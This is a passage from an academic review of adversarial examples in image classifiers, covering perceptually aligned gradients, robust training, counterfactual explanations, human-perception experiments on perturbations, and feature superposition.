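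Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for two findings. The first is that a single gradient, taken at a photograph, may highlight the object. The second is that following the gradient for many steps may generate a picture of the class. An explanation of one prediction normally uses a single gradient, so the generated pictures are less direct evidence about such explanations.

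### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, relate the look of the gradient to how far an image lies from the decision boundary. In the simplest case, a classifier has two classes and the score $w^\top x$, so its gradient is $w$ at every input. The shortest change that flips the label has length

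$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of a given length, the classifier is most robust when its gradient points along the image itself. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of any differentiable score $f$ as $|x^\top\nabla_x f(x)|/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$. In the linear case, alignment and distance to the boundary are the same number.

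In the two-coordinate Gaussian example, a typical positive input is $(1,\,0.1)$. At this input, the most accurate classifier, with weights $(1,100)$, has an alignment of 0.11, and a step of 0.11 flips the label. The more robust classifier, with weights $(1,\,0.1)$, has an alignment of 1.005. Its gradient is parallel to the input, so an attacker has to move the input to the origin to flip the label.

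Etmann and colleagues proved that each logit of a ReLU network equals $x^\top\nabla_x f(x)$ plus a contribution from the network's biases, the constants it adds at each layer. When robustness is measured on the network's local linear approximation, alignment and robustness should still rise together if the biases contribute little to the difference between the two largest logits.

They tested this on networks trained with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which makes networks harder to fool. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST. On ImageNet, the median alignment increased steadily with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, it increased and then levelled off.

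The result for individual images was weaker. On MNIST, the images with the best-aligned gradients were the hardest to attack, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation. The median inner product of image and gradient on ImageNet was close to zero, so for about half the photographs the gradient pointed partly against the image. Alignment rose because these inner products became more spread out in both directions. The theory therefore describes an average tendency and doesn't predict whether the gradient at a particular photograph will be readable.

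Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how recognisable a gradient is. A gradient that copied the photograph, including its background, would get the highest possible score. Adding a constant to all the pixel values changes the score without changing what people see.

A different result from the same experiments bears on step 4, which rejects explanations built on local linearisation. Etmann and colleagues used the logits and their gradients at the original image to estimate the distance to the nearest other class $j$:

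$$\tilde\rho(x)=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_i(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)\|}$$

Here $i$ is the predicted class. The formula uses differences between logits, so adding the same function to every logit does not change the estimate. The estimate correlated closely with the size of the smallest perturbation that a strong attack could find, even on ImageNet, so the local linearisation accurately indicated how easily each prediction could change. However, every network in the experiment was trained with a gradient penalty, which probably made it smoother than an ordinary network.

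### Gradients and the data manifold

Natural photographs fill only a small region of input space, called the data manifold. Changing a photograph of a cat into a plausible photograph of a dog keeps it in this region, while adding static moves it outside. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), Kim, Seo and Jeon proposed that adversarially trained networks have recognisable gradients because those gradients stay closer to the manifold.

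Kim and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, so an image it rebuilds poorly is probably unlike its training data. They attacked standard and adversarially trained networks and measured how far each adversarial example was from its rebuilt version. The distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks, and it shrank further when the attack used in training was stronger.

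Kim and colleagues conjecture that standard training tilts the decision boundary toward directions in which the data hardly vary. The Gaussian example has such a tilt, because the most accurate classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies. They also conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that an attack has to move an image toward real images of the other class. They saw this happen when they trained small networks on two clouds of points in a plane, but left a fuller test to later work.

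Srinivas and colleagues stated the idea more exactly. At a photograph $x$, they split random noise $u$ into a part that runs along the manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. A network is off-manifold robust if the perpendicular part accounts for little of the change in its output $f$. For very small noise,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|\nabla_x f(x)_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}$$

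where $\nabla_x f(x)_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. The left side is low exactly when the gradient lies along the manifold. This follows directly from the linear approximation, so it restates the phenomenon more than it explains it. What still needs explaining is why robust training, which penalises sensitivity in every direction, removes mainly the perpendicular part.

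Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the training data. A network needs some slope along the manifold to tell one class from another, so flattening that slope raises the training loss. The training images don't vary in directions perpendicular to the manifold, so the network can become flat there without raising the loss.

They also argue that a perfect classifier would have gradients of this kind. By Bayes' rule, its gradient is

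$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$$

If the background of a photograph is unrelated to the label, it contributes equally to the density of every class, so the subtraction cancels it, just as a function added to every logit cancels out of the loss gradient. The result involves only the parts of the image that bear on the label, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They hypothesise that a gradient looks meaningful to people if and only if it is confined to the signal.

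The main experiment used 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three methods (adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a gradient-length penalty), each at a range of strengths and with ten random seeds. An autoencoder provided an estimate of the manifold, with 128 directions at each image in the 3,072-dimensional input space. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 4% of its squared length in those 128 directions.

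To measure perceptual alignment, they took a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and computed the direction in which each photograph would become more typical of natural images. They compared this direction with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on the internal activations of AlexNet that has matched human judgements well. All three training methods gave the same pattern:

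| Strength of robust training | Sensitivity to noise off the manifold | Sensitivity to noise along the manifold | Accuracy | Perceptual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Intermediate | Low | Moderate | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Declines |

Alignment peaks at an intermediate strength of robust training, so stronger training does not always give more recognisable gradients. Alignment also declined under excessive training on a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixels. A network that barely responds to changes along the manifold also barely responds to the differences between classes, so it makes sense that it becomes less accurate as its gradients become less recognisable.

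Srinivas and colleagues also placed a letter "A", unrelated to the label, above or below each MNIST digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably. Attacks on privacy suggest a related pattern. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that attackers' success at reconstructing recognisable training faces from a network closely tracks the network's robustness.

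Both manifold studies depend on autoencoders, which usually reproduce broad shapes better than fine detail. A perturbation made of fine detail will therefore count as off the manifold even if that detail predicts the label. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations from standard networks contain predictive patterns. A gradient that points off this estimated manifold is thus less likely to be recognisable to people, but it may still contain patterns that predict the label.

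The Gaussian example also counts against the hypothesis that gradients confined to the signal must look meaningful. Both coordinates predict the label, so the most accurate classifier's gradient lies entirely within the signal. Yet that gradient would look meaningless to people who could perceive only the first coordinate. The hypothesis needs the further assumption that people can see whatever distinguishes the classes.

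### Training for recognisable gradients

If robust training makes gradients recognisable, training for recognisable gradients might make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They minimised

$$\ell_y(x)+\lambda\sum_t\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,v_t(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $v_t(x)$ is a direction in which the image should come to look more like class $t$. In the simpler versions, $v_t(x)$ pointed from the image to a representative of the class, such as the average training image, one arbitrary image or the most similar image in that class. In a more elaborate version, it came from a diffusion model.

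The resulting networks were much more robust than standard ones across several datasets and network designs, and about as robust as adversarially trained networks. Networks with better-aligned gradients were more robust. When Ganz and colleagues added the new term to existing forms of adversarial training, robustness improved by at most 5.25%.

We would expect part of this from geometry. Suppose that each logit's gradient equaled the vector from the image to the average image of its class. The difference between two logit gradients would then point along the line joining the two class averages, whatever the image. In the Gaussian example, the robust classifier's gradient points along this line. Etmann and colleagues had suggested a similar penalty on poor alignment but warned that it might work only by shrinking the gradient. The cosine does not directly reward a shorter gradient, although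 training could still shorten it indirectly.

Recognisable gradients do not logically imply robustness, because the extra term acts on logit gradients. Adding $-c\|x\|^2$, with a large constant $c$, to every logit of a fragile network would make every logit gradient point from the image toward zero. If zero represents the average pixel value, this is close to the direction of every class average, since averages of many photographs are blurred and similar. The network would score well on the extra term, but its predictions and vulnerability would stay the same. Ganz and colleagues partly guarded against such cases by also looking at large targeted attacks, which depend on differences between logits. Their result shows that training toward recognisable gradients usually finds robust networks, though other solutions exist.

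### The images that networks assign to a class

None of this means that an adversarially trained network sees a class as people do. Salvatore and colleagues found that even for the most robust networks, the images they generated by following the gradient from noise varied far more than natural photographs do. They measured this variety with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix, meaning their variances along its principal directions, the ratio is

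$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

A set of images that varies equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others has a participation ratio of $k$. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the ratio was about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks, compared with about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for natural photographs.

Four of the networks show how this relates to what people can recognise. Robust accuracy here refers to an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

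| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | None |
| 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | None |
| 60.04% | 307 for dog, 289 for horse | Dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140 for horse, 133 for dog, 80 for deer | Horse, dog, deer |

After more than a decade of research on defences, even the network with 71.07% robust accuracy misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack. Following its gradient from noise gives a recognisable picture for only a few classes. The second row shows that a network can resist many attacks even when following its gradient from noise produces only more noise.

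Starting from noise is a harder test than taking the gradient at a photograph, where the object is already present. Requiring the network to be over 90% confident in the class also makes the comparison uneven. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 photographs they label correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs. A typical photograph of a dog would not qualify for a robust network's collection of "dog" images. Some of the drop in the participation ratio may therefore occur because the threshold is harder for robust networks to reach.

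Salvatore and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They required a similarity score of 0.6, about twice what a natural photograph gets with a simple description. The images that reached this score for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions. A control text of random letters gave a statistically indistinguishable ratio, and all the images looked like noise. Since meaningless text gives the same result, the number of dimensions can't measure how much CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

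An image can also look like noise and still contain information about the class. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in most of the images that Srinivas and Fleuret generated from a standard network. Salvatore and colleagues' experiments are evidence about what people can recognise and how close any image is to being misclassified.

### Counterfactual explanations and attacks

The same contrast appears when researchers search for a counterfactual explanation of a decision, which is the smallest change that would reverse it. Browne and Swift noted that this search is the same computation as an adversarial attack.

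Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, acknowledged that these are equivalent to adversarial examples but gave two reasons for treating the two differently. First, they argued that attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many values over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and that the result explained nothing. Second, Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because they don't come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift answer that some adversarial images still fool networks when printed and photographed.

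Changing the network makes more difference than either reply suggests. Ganz and colleagues ran targeted attacks with a large perturbation budget on two 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. Only the attacks on the adversarially trained network added visible features of the target class. In the Gaussian example, the nearest counterfactual to $(1,\,0.1)$ also depends on the classifier, and each counterfactual correctly describes its own classifier. For the most accurate classifier, it is about $(0.999,\,-0.01)$, which changes almost nothing but the second coordinate. For the robust classifier, it is $(0,0)$, which removes everything that made the input a typical positive case.

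Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, tried to obtain visible counterfactuals for a standard network without retraining it. They disagree with Browne and Swift's view that the choice of distance can't separate explanations from attacks. Their distance comes from a second, robust network. If $h_k(x)$ is the activation of that network's layer $k$, a small change $\delta$ to an image has the squared length

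$$\sum_k w_k\,\|J_{h_k}(x)\,\delta\|^2$$

where $J_{h_k}(x)$ is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives and $w_k$ adjusts for the layer's size. Changes that the robust network hardly responds to count as short, and changes that strongly alter its features count as long.

Zaher and colleagues search among images that a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, can make. To turn a cat into a dog, for example, they start with a path of generated images from the cat to an arbitrary dog and shorten the path under the new distance. They then release the dog end of the path and pull it toward the cat, while a loss term keeps the standard classifier's label at "dog". They compared this method with four others that also search among generated images. The table gives results for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals.

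| Method | Pixel distance (L2) | Distance in a robust network's features | Semantic margin | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE (penalises pixel distance) | 0.73 | 2.70 | −0.48 | 98% |
| VSGD (no distance penalty) | 1.49 | 2.90 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD (geometry from pixels) | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C (geometry from a standard classifier) | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Method of Zaher and colleagues | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 95% |

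The semantic margin is positive when the new image lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's feature space. All five methods changed the label at least 92% of the time, so success at changing the label is almost no indication of whether people would understand the change. REVISE changed the label most often and with the smallest pixel distance, but it had the worst margin. Many of the images from REVISE and the other earlier methods were in effect adversarial examples, even though a generator had produced them.

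The scores are somewhat biased towards the new method, because robust networks provided both the distance it minimised and two of the measures. Zaher and colleagues did use a different robust network to measure distance, but adversarially trained networks tend to share sensitivities. The method also started from a real image of the target class, and its generator had learned what such images look like, so much of what makes the result recognisable comes from outside the standard classifier. The counterfactual shows that this visible change would alter the classifier's label, but not which part of the change the classifier responded to. That could be the shape of the ears, or a faint texture that the generator added along with them.

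### What a retrained network can explain

A gradient can also be recognisable without describing the network it comes from. Kim and colleagues warn that some explanation methods produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the input image, whatever the network decided. They therefore tested whether adversarial training made gradients better explanations as well as better pictures. They used gradients to rank the pixels in CIFAR-10 images by importance, replaced the most important ones with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. In a second test, they replaced the least important pixels instead. Gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks generally did better on both tests, but those networks were also less accurate on ordinary images.

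As in the pixel-removal tests of Srinivas and Fleuret, a gradient could score well here by marking the object, even if the original network relied on something else. The results are therefore better evidence that the gradients of adversarially trained networks mark predictive pixels than that these gradients are faithful to what the networks use.

Even a perfectly faithful gradient from an adversarially trained network would explain only that network. The gradient changes because adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. In the Gaussian example, the most accurate classifier gives the input $(1,\,0.1)$ a score of 11, of which 10 comes from the second coordinate. The robust classifier gives it a score of 1.01, of which 1 comes from the first. Someone who used the robust classifier's gradient to explain the most accurate classifier's decision would attribute 99% of the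 score to the first coordinate, when 91% of it came from the second.

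## What people see in adversarial perturbations

Step 2 of the pessimistic argument says that people see nothing in an adversarial perturbation that bears on the old label or the new one. Anyone can look at the panda picture and agree, but a glance at one picture could miss a weak effect. Psychologists and machine learning researchers have tested step 2 on larger groups of people, and their experiments address three separate claims:

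- People can detect the perturbation, meaning they notice that someone has altered the picture.
- It biases forced choices, so that people who have to pick a label lean toward the network's wrong one.
- It changes what people see, so that they take the panda for a gibbon.

Someone could notice the static without connecting it to any animal, or lean slightly toward "gibbon" while still seeing a panda, so detection alone is compatible with step 2. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested detection with a survey that showed people 50 images, some unaltered and some perturbed with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and asked which ones were perturbed. The experiments below concern the other two claims.

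### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. People then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations came from attacking ten standard convolutional networks together, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision. The L-infinity budget was 32/255, which is large enough to notice.

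A perturbation this large might cause errors just by degrading the image, so Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbations had the same amount of noise but changed the predictions of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time. People made more errors with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

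In another test, neither label was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted animal more than half the time, which poor image quality can't explain. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

These results support the second claim. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally did not change the class for someone with unlimited time. In a later version of the cat and dog test, 50 people with no time limit still misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap may arise because the upright perturbation hides parts of the animal.

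Attacking ten networks at once favours patterns that the networks share. Nakkiran's attack instead cancelled shared patterns to isolate one network's quirks. When Elsayed and colleagues used fewer networks on a picture of a cat, the result looked less like a dog. Their experiment therefore gives little evidence of what people would see in the gradient of a single network.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

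Veerabadran and colleagues later used L-infinity budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, a range that includes the sizes common in research on attacks. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The perturbations came from six networks trained for ordinary accuracy and had to keep working when the image was rotated, scaled or shifted.

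The most informative of these experiments used photographs that showed neither of two target classes. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed toward "cat" and another toward "truck". People had to say which copy looked more like a cat and, in other blocks of trials, which looked more like a truck, so someone who always chose the more distorted copy would be right half the time. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the copy perturbed toward the class they were asked about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

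At the smallest budget, 2/255, people chose it 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people guessed whenever they noticed no difference, the perturbation determined about one in 25 of their choices. The same calculation gives about seven in ten for the network. The human effect is statistically reliable but small, with a Cohen's d of 0.18 (the average bias divided by its standard deviation across people).

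When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The study therefore supports the second claim and counts against the third for perturbations of this size. Step 2 is false if it means that people do not respond to the perturbation at all, but it is close to true if it describes only what they notice.

How much people respond also depends on the network's design. In another experiment, with 396 people and a budget of 16/255, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from vision transformers with those from convolutional networks. People more often thought the transformer version looked like the target class, and the effect was much larger, with a Cohen's d of 0.91. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, often along outlines in the photograph. Even without robust training, some networks apparently produce more recognisable perturbations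 than others.

### Guessing the machine's label

A dispute over a different set of experiments illustrates how a forced choice can overstate what people see. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) recruited 1,800 people online. In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess what label a machine had given a picture. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered. The machines were standard neural networks, including AlexNet.

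Most of the pictures differed from the panda example. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had adjusted until a network confidently labeled them. Others were digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and virtual objects with altered textures. All the alterations were visible, and the evolutionary algorithm did not use gradients.

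Zhou and Firestone emphasised how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this count treats someone who matched the machine on two images out of 48 the same as someone who matched it on all of them. By their calculation, the method would report 45% agreement even if the participants wore blindfolds. They computed the average agreement instead:

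| Pictures | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, all labels shown | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
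| Objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every test, but often not by much. Dujmović and colleagues argue that people were guessing from superficial features such as colour, and that random wrong options made this easy. They replaced the random options with plausible ones. For a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5% in the group given plausible alternatives and 49.8% in another group given random ones. Chance was 25%, and each group had 100 people.

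This is good evidence that people can't identify the machine's label from the picture alone. However, Dujmović and colleagues chose alternative labels that fitted the picture, so 28.5% also means that the machine's label fitted about as well as the alternatives. The pictures contain features relevant to the machine's label, but many other classes share those features.

Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images that AlexNet or an 18-layer ResNet labelled confidently, but people agreed with the labels no more often than chance. They also selected 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. When the alternative labels were plausible, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. An image can therefore transfer well between networks even if people can't recognise it.

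Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture. They suggested that the limits of human eyesight, rather than of human concepts, might explain this. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot explain people's failures with plainly visible patterns. It could still explain much of the failure with tiny perturbations. However, the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured at 2/255 suggests that the eye picks up some of the signal.

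### Perturbations from robust networks

Robust networks give the clearest evidence for the third claim, that a perturbation can change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal, including the one in the original photograph. The perturbations came from four 50-layer ResNets, one standard and three adversarially trained, and had L2 budgets of up to 30 in the main tests.

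Perturbations of length up to 30, made with a network trained against attacks of length 3, led people to choose something other than the original animal in about 90% of their answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same length limit, had little effect.

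Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because random noise of the same length does not stop people recognising objects, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a budget of 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, and it is about two and a half times the greatest length that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The result doesn't show that a robust network's perturbations would change what people see if they were as small as the one in the panda example.

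Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect probably does not depend on people being rushed. The attack may have added enough of the new animal to the image that people were right to report it. Either way, people saw how the perturbation related to the new label, so step 2 fails for robust networks at this budget.

Even here, forcing people to choose can exaggerate what they see. When the starting image was random noise, people chose the target animal 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. Noise contains no original animal to compete with the target, so people may choose the target because of only a faint resemblance.

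The standard network's near-zero effect seems to conflict with the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found. Their test was more sensitive because people compared two versions of the same photograph, so they could not base their choice on the original object. They also attacked six networks together, while Gaziv and colleagues attacked one.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found a similar contrast in models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations revealed brain-like directions in the robust models but not in the standard ones. Most of its analyses used perturbations so small that people in a pilot test could not detect them.

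People can also differ in whether they recognise a pattern. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images near networks' decision boundaries and used them to steer individual observers' choices. People took longer to judge the images they disagreed about more. Tuning a network to one person's answers improved its predictions of that person by about 2%.

### Reasonable mistakes

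Ross and Doshi-Velez ran an earlier pilot study, reported in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, in which people could reject every label. They showed each of 11 people 30 attacked images of digits, either handwritten digits from MNIST or house numbers from SVHN. The attacks had fooled a standard network, one trained by distillation, or one trained with a penalty on its loss gradient. Some attacks changed the image enough to turn one digit into another.

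People who did not know the original digit gave the two labels they found most plausible, or said that no label fitted. Ross and Doshi-Velez counted a mistake as reasonable if a person found the attacker's target plausible or could not recognise any digit.

| People's judgement | Standard network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
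| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The gradient penalty made mistakes look more reasonable on both datasets, but each percentage is based on only 50 to 60 judgements. The differences from the standard network in how often people found a mistake unreasonable were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The definition also counts a ruined image as a reasonable mistake. The results agree with the work of Gaziv and colleagues but are only weak additional evidence.

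### Where robust networks and people disagree

A robust network can produce recognisable perturbations without dividing images into classes as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

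Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. These figures are better than they sound, because exactly one of the two classifiers in each trial matches the person, so the average over all four has to be 50%. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others, but none did.

Seventeen other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, provide better evidence. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues did not limit the pictures to small changes to a photograph, and they searched for them without using gradients. The result therefore limits what we can infer about a network's classes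 from a recognisable gradient, but it doesn't contradict the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues.

### Is human recognition the right standard?

All these experiments treat human recognition as the test of whether a perturbation is meaningful. The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions this standard in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. He starts from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald found before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", yet we expect future emeralds to be green. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

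W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. He also thought that mature sciences would gradually stop relying on this inborn sense of similarity. Buckner suggests that neural networks may offer science a different starting point. If a pattern reliably predicts new cases, our failure to recognise it may result from our own history and be no evidence about whether the pattern is real. Buckner's main example is protein folding, where networks have made better predictions than human specialists.

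In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner says that some predictive patterns may be artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph. A flare can help someone predict that there was a bright light near the edge of the frame, but it comes from the camera, not the scene. Buckner therefore calls for a way to tell which patterns belong to the world and which are by-products of the networks.

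Buckner's argument applies only to perturbations that contain a predictive pattern. Its premise, which Buckner calls an "unavoidable conclusion", is that the features behind adversarial examples are not just the result of overfitting. But Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples with almost no predictive pattern.

Buckner also takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, although Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition refers only to whether a feature's correlation with the label holds under attack. A non-robust feature might be a small part of something visible, as Springer and colleagues proposed. The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured also suggest that people can perceive these patterns to some degree.

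A pattern that predicts well today may also fail when conditions change, as the comparison with "green" and "grue" illustrates. Non-robust features mostly failed in this way in Mouton and colleagues' tests on corrupted medical images. Such patterns are real enough to predict labels on similar images, but they are a poor basis for general scientific claims.

Buckner (2021) also defends the possibility that networks classify adversarial examples correctly. This is hard to accept for the panda image, which is a photograph of a panda. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and a mistake need not be a departure from human opinion. Whether a number is prime, for instance, does not depend on what people say about it. Likewise, "panda" is the correct label because of the animal photographed, and a pattern that usually predicts gibbons can still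 be misleading in this picture.

Human recognition is therefore a poor test of whether a gradient contains information, but it still matters for explanations, which people have to understand. Buckner points out that explanations based on patterns we can never grasp may not give us the feeling of understanding that some philosophers consider essential. Such explanations could still be useful. For example, a pathologist who can't see the faint texture that a classifier relies on could blur it out of the slide image and check whether the classifier's diagnosis changes.

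## Features that overlap inside the network

A network could use only sensible features and still have a gradient that looks like noise if its representations of those features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a network represents each feature, such as "curve" or "floppy ear", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer stores more than $m$ features, so some of their directions overlap.

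Suppose a layer stores feature $j$ along a direction $w_j$ of length 1, with a strength $a_j(x)$ that depends on the input. The layer's activations are then $h(x)=\sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$. If a later part of the network reads feature 1 by projecting $h$ onto $w_1$, it gets

$$r_1(x)=a_1(x)+\sum_{j\ne1}(w_1^\top w_j)\,a_j(x)$$

The sum is called interference, and it carries over to the gradient:

$$\nabla_x r_1=\nabla_x a_1+\sum_{j\ne1}(w_1^\top w_j)\,\nabla_x a_j$$

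If feature 1 detects dog snouts and overlaps slightly with detectors for wheels, brickwork and hundreds of other things, the gradient of the snout readout contains a faint pattern for each of them. People might recognise any one of these patterns alone, but the sum could look like static. The gradients of the averaging networks described earlier also mix many patterns, but only from the classes being compared. With superposition, the patterns can come from anything the network stores.

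### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case is a layer with two neurons that stores three features at 120 degrees to one another, along $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The inner product of each pair is $-0.5$, so

$$r_1=a_1-0.5\,a_2-0.5\,a_3$$

If we treat the three strengths as the inputs, the gradient of the first readout is $(1,-0.5,-0.5)$. An attacker who can change each feature by $\epsilon$ can raise the first and lower the other two, moving the readout by $2\epsilon$. If each feature had its own dimension, the gradient would be $(1,0,0)$ and the same attacker could move the readout by only $\epsilon$. The two entries of $-0.5$ are faithful because the readout responds to those features. But if the features occur independently, these entries don't help predict whether feature 1 is present.

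This overlap causes few errors on ordinary inputs. If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the first readout is $-0.5$, and a ReLU turns that into the correct answer, zero. Errors arise only when two features occur together, which happens in about 0.7% of inputs if each feature appears in 5% of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weakness can remain even with unlimited training data, because overlapping storage is the best solution when features are rare. This weakness therefore differs from the vulnerability that comes from fitting wrong labels.

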